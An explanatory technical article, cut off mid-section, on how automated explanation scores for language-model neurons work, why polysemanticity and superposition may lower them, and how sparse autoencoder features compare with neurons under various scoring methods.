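# Polysemantic neurons, sparse autoencoder features and automated explanation scores

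## How neuron explanations are scored, and why OpenAI suspected polysemanticity

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. It is a branch of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers used to inspect a network's parts by hand, which is slow for a small network and hopeless for one with tens of billions of parameters. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to help score each explanation.

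Most of the explanations scored poorly. The team suggested that one possible reason is polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how researchers now apply model-written descriptions both to neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations in units meant to have one meaning each. Explanation scores are part of the case for preferring these features, so it matters whether a low score means that a neuron is hard to understand, and whether polysemanticity causes the low score.

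### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which 48 successive layers update. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's numbers separately. The MLP block has a hidden layer of 6,400 values, each called a neuron, so the 48 layers have 307,200 neurons in total. A neuron's value at a given token is its activation, and the neuron "fires" on tokens where its activation is large.

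Monosemantic neurons are easy to interpret because they respond mainly to one kind of input. For example, researchers have found a neuron that fires on French text and little else. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in a language model responds to six short phrases with no common theme, and one in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Polysemanticity is the name for that observation, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features (here, properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If the network gives each feature one of these directions, and few features are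 present at any one time, the features interfere little with one another. Since there are then more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

So superposition implies polysemanticity, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network might have two neurons and two features, of strengths *x* and *y*, with the first neuron's activation equal to *x* + *y* and the second's equal to *x* − *y*. Both neurons respond to both features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The features don't line up with the neurons, but half the sum of the two activations gives back *x*. In a case like this, a change of axes is enough to make every unit monosemantic. Under superposition, no change of axes can do this because there are too few axes. It takes more units than the layer has neurons, and sparse autoencoders supply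 them.

### How the score works

An explainer model writes explanations of the neurons in a subject model, GPT-2 XL, and a simulator model tests those explanations. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

The team first ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on the released code, describes the sample as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, the team gave the explainer the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on OpenAI's paper, instead gives the figures as 50,000 texts and the top 20. The explainer replied with a short phrase such as "days of the week" or "color-related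 words".

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) recounts that showing the explainer more than five excerpts barely helped, and that adding tokens with weaker activations lowered the scores.

The simulator then receives the phrase and some excerpts that were not given to the explainer, without their activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each token, it assigns a probability to each possible value, and the prediction is the average of the values weighted by those probabilities. If the simulator gives a 10 percent chance to 0, 70 percent to 1 and 20 percent to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

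The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*, with the tokens of all the excerpts pooled together:

score = covariance(*a*, *s*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *s*)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they barely track them. The arbitrary 0-to-10 scale doesn't affect the score, because rescaling or shifting either set of numbers leaves their correlation unchanged.

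Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first change to the second, so an explanation gets 1 if substituting the simulator's predictions changes nothing and 0 if it does no better than substituting the average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the team used correlation for most of the work after finding it a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people tend to prefer higher-scoring explanations.

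A neuron explanation's score depends a good deal on which excerpts the simulator is given. Random-only scoring uses excerpts drawn at random, but most neurons fire rarely. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about once in 156 excerpts of 64 tokens, and if it never fires in the sample, the correlation is undefined. Top-and-random scoring also includes excerpts where the neuron is known to fire strongly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe each published score as based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random.

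Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixture, which concerns polysemanticity. A neuron with many meanings may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does. Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if somebody solved that problem. Top-and-random scoring gives an estimate because it puts most of the weight on the neuron's strongest activations, which deliberately makes it lenient towards polysemantic neurons.

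### What one missing meaning costs

How much should polysemanticity lower the score? A simplified neuron that is either on or off at each token gives a usable answer. Suppose the explanation, too, predicts only "on" or "off". Every token then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where the neuron is on and the explanation predicts it; false positives (FP), where the explanation predicts a firing that does not happen; false negatives (FN), where the neuron fires without a prediction; and true negatives (TN), where both are off. For variables of this kind the correlation becomes

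(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Neurons fire rarely, so TN dwarfs the other three counts. Divide the top and the bottom by TN. On top, TP is left, minus a term FP × FN / TN that is close to zero. Under the root, the last two brackets both become 1 plus something close to zero. What remains is

TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)]

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real firings that the explanation predicts, TP / (TP + FN). The expression above is the square root of their product:

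score ≈ √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the limit in full, with a version for the proof checker Lean. (Ecologists had noted it earlier, for the quite different purpose of measuring how often two species turn up at the same sites.)

If the neuron instead has *m* unrelated, equally common meanings, an explanation might describe only one of them, but perfectly. Every firing it predicts is real, so precision is 1. It predicts only one in *m* of the real firings, so recall is 1/*m*. The score is about 1/√*m*, or 0.71 for two meanings, 0.58 for three, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten.

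The short formula is a good approximation. If a neuron fires on 50 names of fish and 50 legal terms in a sample of 10,000 tokens, and its explanation is "names of fish", the exact correlation is 0.705 and the formula gives 0.707.

An explanation can name more than one meaning. If it names *k* of a neuron's *m* equally common meanings, the score is about √(*k*/*m*), so an explanation that covers five of ten meanings scores about 0.71. In practice, explainers seem to be bad at naming several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that write an explanation in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts. Some meanings may also be more common than others. If an explanation is never wrong about the firings it predicts, its score is roughly the square root of the share of firings it covers, so a score of 0.8 requires coverage of 64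 percent.

The formula weights precision and recall equally. An explanation that covers only half of a neuron's activity scores 0.71, and so does one that covers all of it plus an equal number of tokens on which the neuron is inactive. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the neuron has a second meaning or GPT-4 described its only meaning too broadly.

Real activations are graded, and strong ones weigh more in a correlation than weak ones. Top-and-random scoring can also miss a rare second meaning. Suppose a neuron's strongest activations all come from one meaning, which the explanation names, and a second meaning occurs on one token in a thousand. The second meaning can lower the score only if it appears in the five random excerpts. Those excerpts total 320 tokens, so the chance that it appears is about 27 percent. The neuron can therefore score close to 1 even though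 it is polysemantic. The 1/√*m* rule is best read as describing a large random sample, or a neuron whose strongest activations come from a mixture of meanings.

### The scores for GPT-2 XL

The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variance in a neuron's activity that the predictions account for, which is about 2 percent for an explanation with the average score. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that the "vast majority" of the explanations score poorly.

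OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data. Both counts are around half a percent of all the neurons or less. Even with a looser threshold, only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, had explanations that captured more than half of the variance, which takes a score of about 0.71. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting".

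Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early ones. Scores also fell steeply as the subject model got larger; Atkinson and Feucht use the word "plummet". OpenAI thought the two trends might be the same, since a larger model has more of the later layers that are hard to explain. A more capable explainer raised the average score, but slowly. OpenAI rated GPT-4's explanations as worse than people's, which also scored low.

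Lee and colleagues reran part of the procedure on 480 neurons spread evenly over the layers, using GPT-4 as the explainer and a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the simulator. The average score was 0.12, close to the original. Another 480 neurons, chosen because their published scores were above 0.35, averaged 0.23. The weaker simulator probably caused part of that drop, but some drop is also expected when neurons are selected for high scores on a noisy measure and then scored again. A single neuron's published score is a rough figure because it is based on ten excerpts.

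For polysemanticity alone to explain a score of 0.15 in the simplified model, 1/√*m* must equal 0.15, which makes *m* about 44. A typical neuron would then need about 44 equally common meanings, with GPT-4 describing one of them perfectly and missing the others. Some neurons may be like that, but a vague or partly wrong explanation can also score 0.15 when a neuron has far fewer meanings, or only one.

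### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI mentioned polysemanticity in its announcement when listing the method's limitations. The team had asked for short explanations, and they noted that a neuron's behavior may be too complex to describe briefly. For example, neurons could be highly polysemantic, or they "could represent single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". The team presented both as possibilities and did not estimate how many neurons fit either description.

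The two possibilities are hard to tell apart by looking only at what a neuron fires on. Suppose a neuron fires on 7, 13, 41 and 89. A reader who has never heard of prime numbers would see an arbitrary list and could reasonably conclude that the neuron is polysemantic, even though it has a single, precise meaning.

OpenAI also blamed low scores partly on the explainer, mentioning many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. Lee and colleagues similarly blamed both neurons that have no simple function and the method's failure to detect functions that do exist. Later papers often make stronger claims. Liu and colleagues, for example, begin by calling polysemanticity widespread and a fundamental challenge to interpreting neurons.

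Bills and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on the question. In the first, which the paper calls direction finding, they dropped the assumption that the unit to explain has to be a neuron. A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its neurons, and its activation at each token is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the meaningful units of a layer are spread over many neurons, for whatever reason, some directions should be easier to explain than the neurons are.

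To find directions that could be explained well, the team started from random ones. They had GPT-4 explain a direction and simulate its activations in the usual way. Then they held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction's weights so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. They could do this by gradient ascent because, with the simulated activations fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the weights. GPT-4 then explained the adjusted direction, and the team repeated the process.

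Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. The directions' average is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 percent of individual neurons.

The explainer and the simulator were the same for these directions as for the neurons, so GPT-4 can evidently produce high scores for suitable units, and the neurons' low scores cannot come entirely from a general inability to explain or simulate. But the experimenters found each direction by adjusting thousands of weights to raise its score, and nobody tuned the neurons this way. That difference alone could be expected to produce a large gap. The evidence would be stronger if the directions also did well on a test that played no part in choosing them, such as ablation scoring. The average score also doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL uses these directions,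 or how much of the layer's activity they cover together. Even if the directions are easier to explain, that would not single out superposition as the cause, because the two-neuron network with activations *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* also has directions that are easier to explain than its neurons.

In the second experiment, the team trained subject models with a sparser activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, so that fewer neurons were active at a time. Explanation scores went up, as one would predict if ordinary neurons score badly because they respond to too many different things and sparsity forces them to specialize. But a neuron that fires on fewer tokens may also be easier to simulate for reasons unrelated to how many meanings it has. OpenAI has since taken the idea of changing the model much further. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*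 describes training models in which most of the internal connections are zero, in the hope of making the neurons easier to understand. OpenAI judged these models by the size of the smallest part of the network that could still do a given task, not by explanation scores. It found that bigger and sparser models could be more capable while using simpler circuits.

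## Sparse autoencoder features score higher than neurons

Bills and colleagues tuned directions to raise their explanation scores, and so found some that GPT-4 could explain. A sparse autoencoder also finds directions, but researchers train it only to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. They write and score explanations of those units afterwards, so a high score is more informative than it is for a direction tuned to score well. From here on, "feature" means one of these units, together with its direction in activation space.

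### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder half of the network turns a vector of activations *x*, recorded at one token, into a vector *f* with one number per feature. The decoder half then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define the two steps like this:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation. *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are offsets, and training adjusts all four. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results.

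Training minimizes the average of this loss over a very large number of tokens:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the activations tiny and the directions long, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1.

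Without the penalty, training would not favor features that differ from the neurons. If the neurons' activations are never negative, an autoencoder with at least as many features as neurons can reconstruct them perfectly by copying each neuron, including the polysemantic ones, into its own feature.

The penalty discourages an autoencoder from copying the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents computer code as the activations (1, 0), Korean as (0, 1) and recipes as (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to code and recipes and the second to Korean and recipes. At a token in a recipe, an autoencoder that copies the neurons needs activations of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. An autoencoder with a recipe feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8), needs a single activation of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the recipe feature incurs a smaller penalty,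 so training favors it.

This works only if the properties rarely occur together. A page that mixed code and Korean in the right proportions would also produce (0.6, 0.8), and the recipe feature would fire by mistake. In general, nobody can recover three unknown numbers from two known ones, but it becomes possible when most of the unknowns are zero, which superposition also requires.

The encoder has to keep the recipe feature off when the text is Korean, even though the two directions overlap. The offset *b* can do this by acting as a threshold, so that the feature stays at zero unless the activations point strongly enough in its direction. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in this example, so a lower threshold is enough.

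The loss does not measure meaning, and the penalty can also favor features that are too narrow. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of physics along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. When both are present, two separate features add 2 to the penalty, while a single feature for "the" in physics texts adds √2, or about 1.41. In one of their larger autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They believe the model does use such combinations to some extent. Still, a narrow feature is probably easier to describe in a phrase, so the penalty might raise explanation scores even where it splits one meaning into several.

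Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to more powerful algorithms for finding sparse directions, partly because a stronger algorithm might recover properties that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. The autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### Features against other directions in the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied OpenAI's score to features from Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers, which has 512 dimensions in this model. Their autoencoder had 1,024 features and used the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

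They compared the features with four other sets of directions. The first was the default basis, which is the 512 coordinates of the residual stream, and the second was a set of random directions. The third came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The fourth came from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. In practice, these are the directions whose activations look least like a bell curve. For each method, they scored 150 directions on a mix of top and random excerpts, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

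The features had clearly higher average scores in the early layers, but this advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that the features there may be more complex. Some features may also be easier to describe by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 received only the text that activates them. For example, one last-layer feature fires on tokens inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely.

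Individual scores varied widely. These are the first five features from layer 1, in an arbitrary order, so nobody picked them for their scores:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
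| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31, which isn't comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL's neurons because the subject model and the simulator were both different. The description with the highest score names two unrelated things, so a feature can apparently score fairly well without being monosemantic.

Top-and-random scoring can overstate the quality of an explanation in the residual stream. If a direction's activation stays high throughout a passage full of numbers, a simulator given the explanation "numbers" can distinguish that passage from random ones. The correlation will then be high even if the simulator predicts none of the differences between tokens within the passage. Cunningham and colleagues also worried that mixing top and random excerpts made the task too easy, so they rescored the directions on random excerpts alone. The scores fell considerably,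 but the features still scored higher than the other directions, especially in the early layers. The team thinks this check underrates the features because they fire on fewer tokens than the other directions do.

A feature's threshold also removes weak, noisy activity, and the other directions have no threshold. To test whether this explained the features' higher scores, the team limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active at each token to the average number of active features. This closed only a small fraction of the gap.

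A more serious limitation is that none of these directions is a neuron. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meanings to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, and Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinates no easier to explain than random directions. Features that score higher than those coordinates might still score lower than neurons. The choice of baseline has mattered a great deal in research on circuits, the sets of units that carry out particular tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better method of selecting neurons, they were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

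Cunningham and colleagues tested MLP neurons in an appendix and described the results as mixed. They found many features that were easier to explain than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never fired on any of the text. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have less than half of them active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. This also biases the comparison towards features, because the average excludes dead features but includes neurons with no clear meaning.

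Features may score well for reasons other than undoing superposition. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions also scored higher than the alternatives, even though undoing superposition should take more features than dimensions. Their features were about as easy to explain as those in larger dictionaries. The small dictionaries may have gained from a change of axes alone, like the one that recovers *x* from *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Sparse firing may also help a little by itself, since there was a correlation of about 0.2 between a feature's score and how skewed its activations are (usually low and occasionally high). Alternatively, the layer may be in superposition, with a small dictionary picking out only some of its properties, each of them cleanly. The smaller dictionaries rebuilt the activations less accurately, which fits this explanation but doesn't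 establish it.

The reconstructions also lose information that the model uses. Replacing the activations in layer 2 with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40.

### Features against neurons from the same layer

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared features directly with the neurons they came from. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

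One of these features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98 percent of those where its activation is above 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and only a small part of that mixture is Arabic. The team chose this feature because a program can easily recognize Arabic script, so the feature may be clearer than most.

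To learn about typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without being told which were which. Each sample came from one interval of activation strength between zero and the unit's maximum. The team covered the whole range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the texts that activate them most. Ratings went up to 14 and were based on how confident Jermyn was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit makes more likely to come next.

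The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the ratings are the judgment of Jermyn alone, who had helped develop the method. The blinding may also have been weak, since a rater who expects neurons to look incoherent can often guess which units are neurons.

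The team then used Anthropic's own language model, Claude 2, to test many more units. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations in 60 excerpts of nine tokens. Of these excerpts, 24 came from below the top interval of activation, and another 20 contained the tokens that activate the unit most strongly, but in other contexts. OpenAI's mixture of top and random excerpts, by contrast, mostly tests whether an explanation can separate strong activations from zero. The score was a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and real activations. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

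Covering the full range of activations probably widened the gap between features and neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. They found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their top activations, and were harder to interpret only across the full range.

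But the gap also depends on including plenty of text where the unit fires. Such text made up half of the excerpts. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the tokens to match ordinary text, many features' scores dropped to nearly zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so a few false predictions can outnumber the real firings. For example, if a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its explanation predicts every firing but also predicts a false one on one token in 1,000, then recall is 1 but precision is only 1/11, and √(precision × recall) gives a score of about 0.30.

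Features can score high without a trained model or a fully trained autoencoder. Features from a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the original transformer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Bricken and colleagues' output-token test is more convincing on this point. They gave Claude a unit's explanation and 100 tokens, half random and half from those the unit makes most likely to come next, and asked which tokens would plausibly follow. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent. For the shuffled copy, it did no better than guessing. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so a feature's effect on the output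 is independent evidence about what it represents.

The averages leave out 460 of the 4,096 features: 168 that never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million. These exclusions can't account for the difference, because the features' average on the output-token test would still be about 71 percent if Claude had only guessed for all 460.

The remaining features were less consistent with their explanations at low activations than at high ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, and that some polysemanticity may go unnoticed at low activations.

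The features also leave out part of what the layer does. The MLP layer improves the model's next-token predictions, and the autoencoder's reconstruction keeps 79 percent of that improvement. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5 percent. The neurons keep all of it by definition, so the test compares them with an incomplete set of units that is easier to explain. The missing 21 percent could include the parts of what the layer does that are hardest to explain.

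### Features against neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model with 512 neurons is tiny, so its features might be unusually simple. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer and working with it takes less compute.

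They compared these features with MLP neurons from earlier layers, whose outputs feed into the residual stream. Neurons are a more relevant baseline than the stream's coordinates. But the features and the neurons describe different sets of activations, so the comparison is less direct than the one in the one-layer model.

The team first checked that the autoencoder had not just rediscovered neurons. They took a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder and searched all the earlier layers for the neuron most correlated with each feature. For 82 percent of the features, that correlation was 0.3 or less. They also inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

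Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then used Bricken and colleagues' method to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. The features again scored significantly higher on average. The team charts the gap but doesn't state the averages, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage is larger or smaller than in the one-layer model.

Opus also rated how well each explanation fitted the texts that activate the unit, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Features scored higher than neurons from the previous layer. This rating is close to recall, so a neuron with several unrelated meanings should score badly.

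The rating doesn't measure precision, because Opus is never shown texts that match the explanation but leave the unit inactive. An overly broad explanation may therefore score well. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, since it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they tested a Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages, and it had the highest average activation of any feature in every one.

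As in the one-layer model, features were less specific at low activations. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature occur on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic names features after their top examples and shows samples from evenly spaced levels of activation, without giving the share of activations at each level. If most of a feature's activations are weak, such a sample makes the feature look more specific than it usually is. The same objection applies to Jermyn's ratings, which also used samples from evenly spaced intervals.

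Templeton and colleagues consider weak activations less important because strong ones have the most effect on the model's behavior. They add that rounding the weakest activations down to zero can make features more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much. The same rounding might also make neurons more specific.

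## What a high explanation score does and does not show

The higher scores of sparse autoencoder features are good news only if a higher score means that people understand a unit better. By 2024, OpenAI's own researchers had doubts about this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. The paper doesn't test whether features are easier to explain than neurons. An appendix charts explanation scores for autoencoders of different sizes, using 400 random features from each, but the team found it hard to read any trend in the scores. In the main text, they criticized the score and measured something else.

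### Explanations that are too broad

Gao and colleagues object that the 2023 score depends too much on recall. Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that predicts firing on every "stop" gets a high score, although it is wrong about most of them.

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and one "stop" in ten follows either word. The explanation "stop" then predicts every real firing, so recall is 1, but nine in ten of its predictions are false, so precision is 0.1. On ordinary text, the correlation is about √(0.1 × 1), or 0.32.

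Top-and-random scoring gives a very different result. The five top excerpts all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the five random ones total 320 tokens. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, there is a 3 percent chance that the random excerpts contain a "stop" on which the feature is inactive. If they don't, the explanation makes no mistakes and scores 1, at least for a feature that is simply on or off. With one false prediction against five correct ones, it would still score 0.91.

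The correlation weights precision and recall equally, so the bias comes from the choice of excerpts. Researchers search for text on which the unit fires, which tests recall, but not for text that fits the explanation and leaves the unit inactive, which would test precision. Bricken and colleagues partly avoided this problem because a third of their excerpts contained a unit's strongest tokens in other contexts.

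According to Gao and colleagues, the problem gets worse in larger autoencoders because their features are sparser and more specific. A narrower feature is easier to describe too broadly. Top-and-random scoring may therefore inflate the scores of features more than those of neurons.

### Measuring precision with token patterns

Measuring the precision of an English explanation requires running a simulator on a large amount of ordinary text to find false predictions, which is extremely expensive with GPT-4. Gao and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method that *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced for neurons. The method's explanations are lists of short token patterns, some with wildcards, and an ordinary program can check them against any amount of text.

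The method starts with a passage in which the unit fires, such as "Whatever happens tonight, don't stop". It finds the shortest stretch ending at the token where the unit fires that still produces at least half of the original activation, which here is "don't stop". It then replaces each remaining context token with a meaningless padding token. If the unit still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Otherwise the token stays in the pattern, as "don't" would here. Foote and colleagues also used a small language model to generate likely substitutes for the important tokens, and kept those that still activated the neuron. This step could add "can't stop".

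Foote and colleagues tested the method on every MLP neuron of a six-layer model, which they chose because its activation function discourages polysemanticity. In the first layer, the patterns had an average precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.84. In the last layer, these fell to 0.38 and 0.68. For comparison, they also tested a list of the tokens on which each neuron had fired, ignoring context. In the last layer, this list had a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.20. Explaining the "don't stop" feature as "stop" also ignores context, and this seems to be a serious mistake for neurons too.

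The patterns can also represent polysemanticity directly. One neuron's patterns fell into three unconnected groups, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. A short English description would probably have left out at least one group.

Gao and colleagues built each feature's patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. The patterns worked best for autoencoders with many features in total and few active at a time. An exception was an autoencoder with 2,048 features, 512 of them active at each token, because many of its features fired so often that predicting them was trivial.

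Most of the team's autoencoders kept only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. This design raised the recall of the patterns by more than half compared with the older L1-penalty design, and lowered their precision only slightly. The team took this as evidence that the new design removes spurious weak activations.

But the autoencoders that were easiest to explain were not the best by every measure. Allowing more features to be active made the token patterns less accurate. Up to a point, though, it also made the autoencoder more likely to have a single feature that tracked a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, and removing a feature affected fewer of the possible next tokens. Features from early layers were easier to describe with token patterns, but later layers did better on the other two measures.

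Token patterns can only describe simple behavior. Some GPT-4 features fire on the same concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. A person might understand such a feature, but no short list of patterns would describe it. Precision or recall may therefore be low because the patterns are too limited, even if the feature is understandable.

Gao and colleagues also examined features by hand. Most features from GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even in randomly chosen activating text. But they found that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better methods and larger autoencoders would fix this. For now, coming from a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee that a unit is monosemantic.

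### An audit of the best-scoring neurons

To check whether high scores are reliable, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and put those explanations through new tests.

The team used two sets of sentences for each neuron. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fitted the explanation.

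Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the examples that fitted their explanations, and half of their firings were on text that did not fit. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

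An on-or-off neuron with this precision and recall would score about 0.57, well below 0.8. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, while the correlation gives weak activations little weight. Their test sentences also gave rare examples of a concept as much weight as common ones. If a neuron fires on "2000" but not "2001", and its explanation names both years, its precision in their test is 0.5 even if "2001" hardly ever occurs.

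Still, these were roughly the best half a percent of explanations, and top-and-random scoring had missed errors of both kinds. The explanations did have some value. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when the team paired neurons with explanations at random.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tense and naming capital cities.

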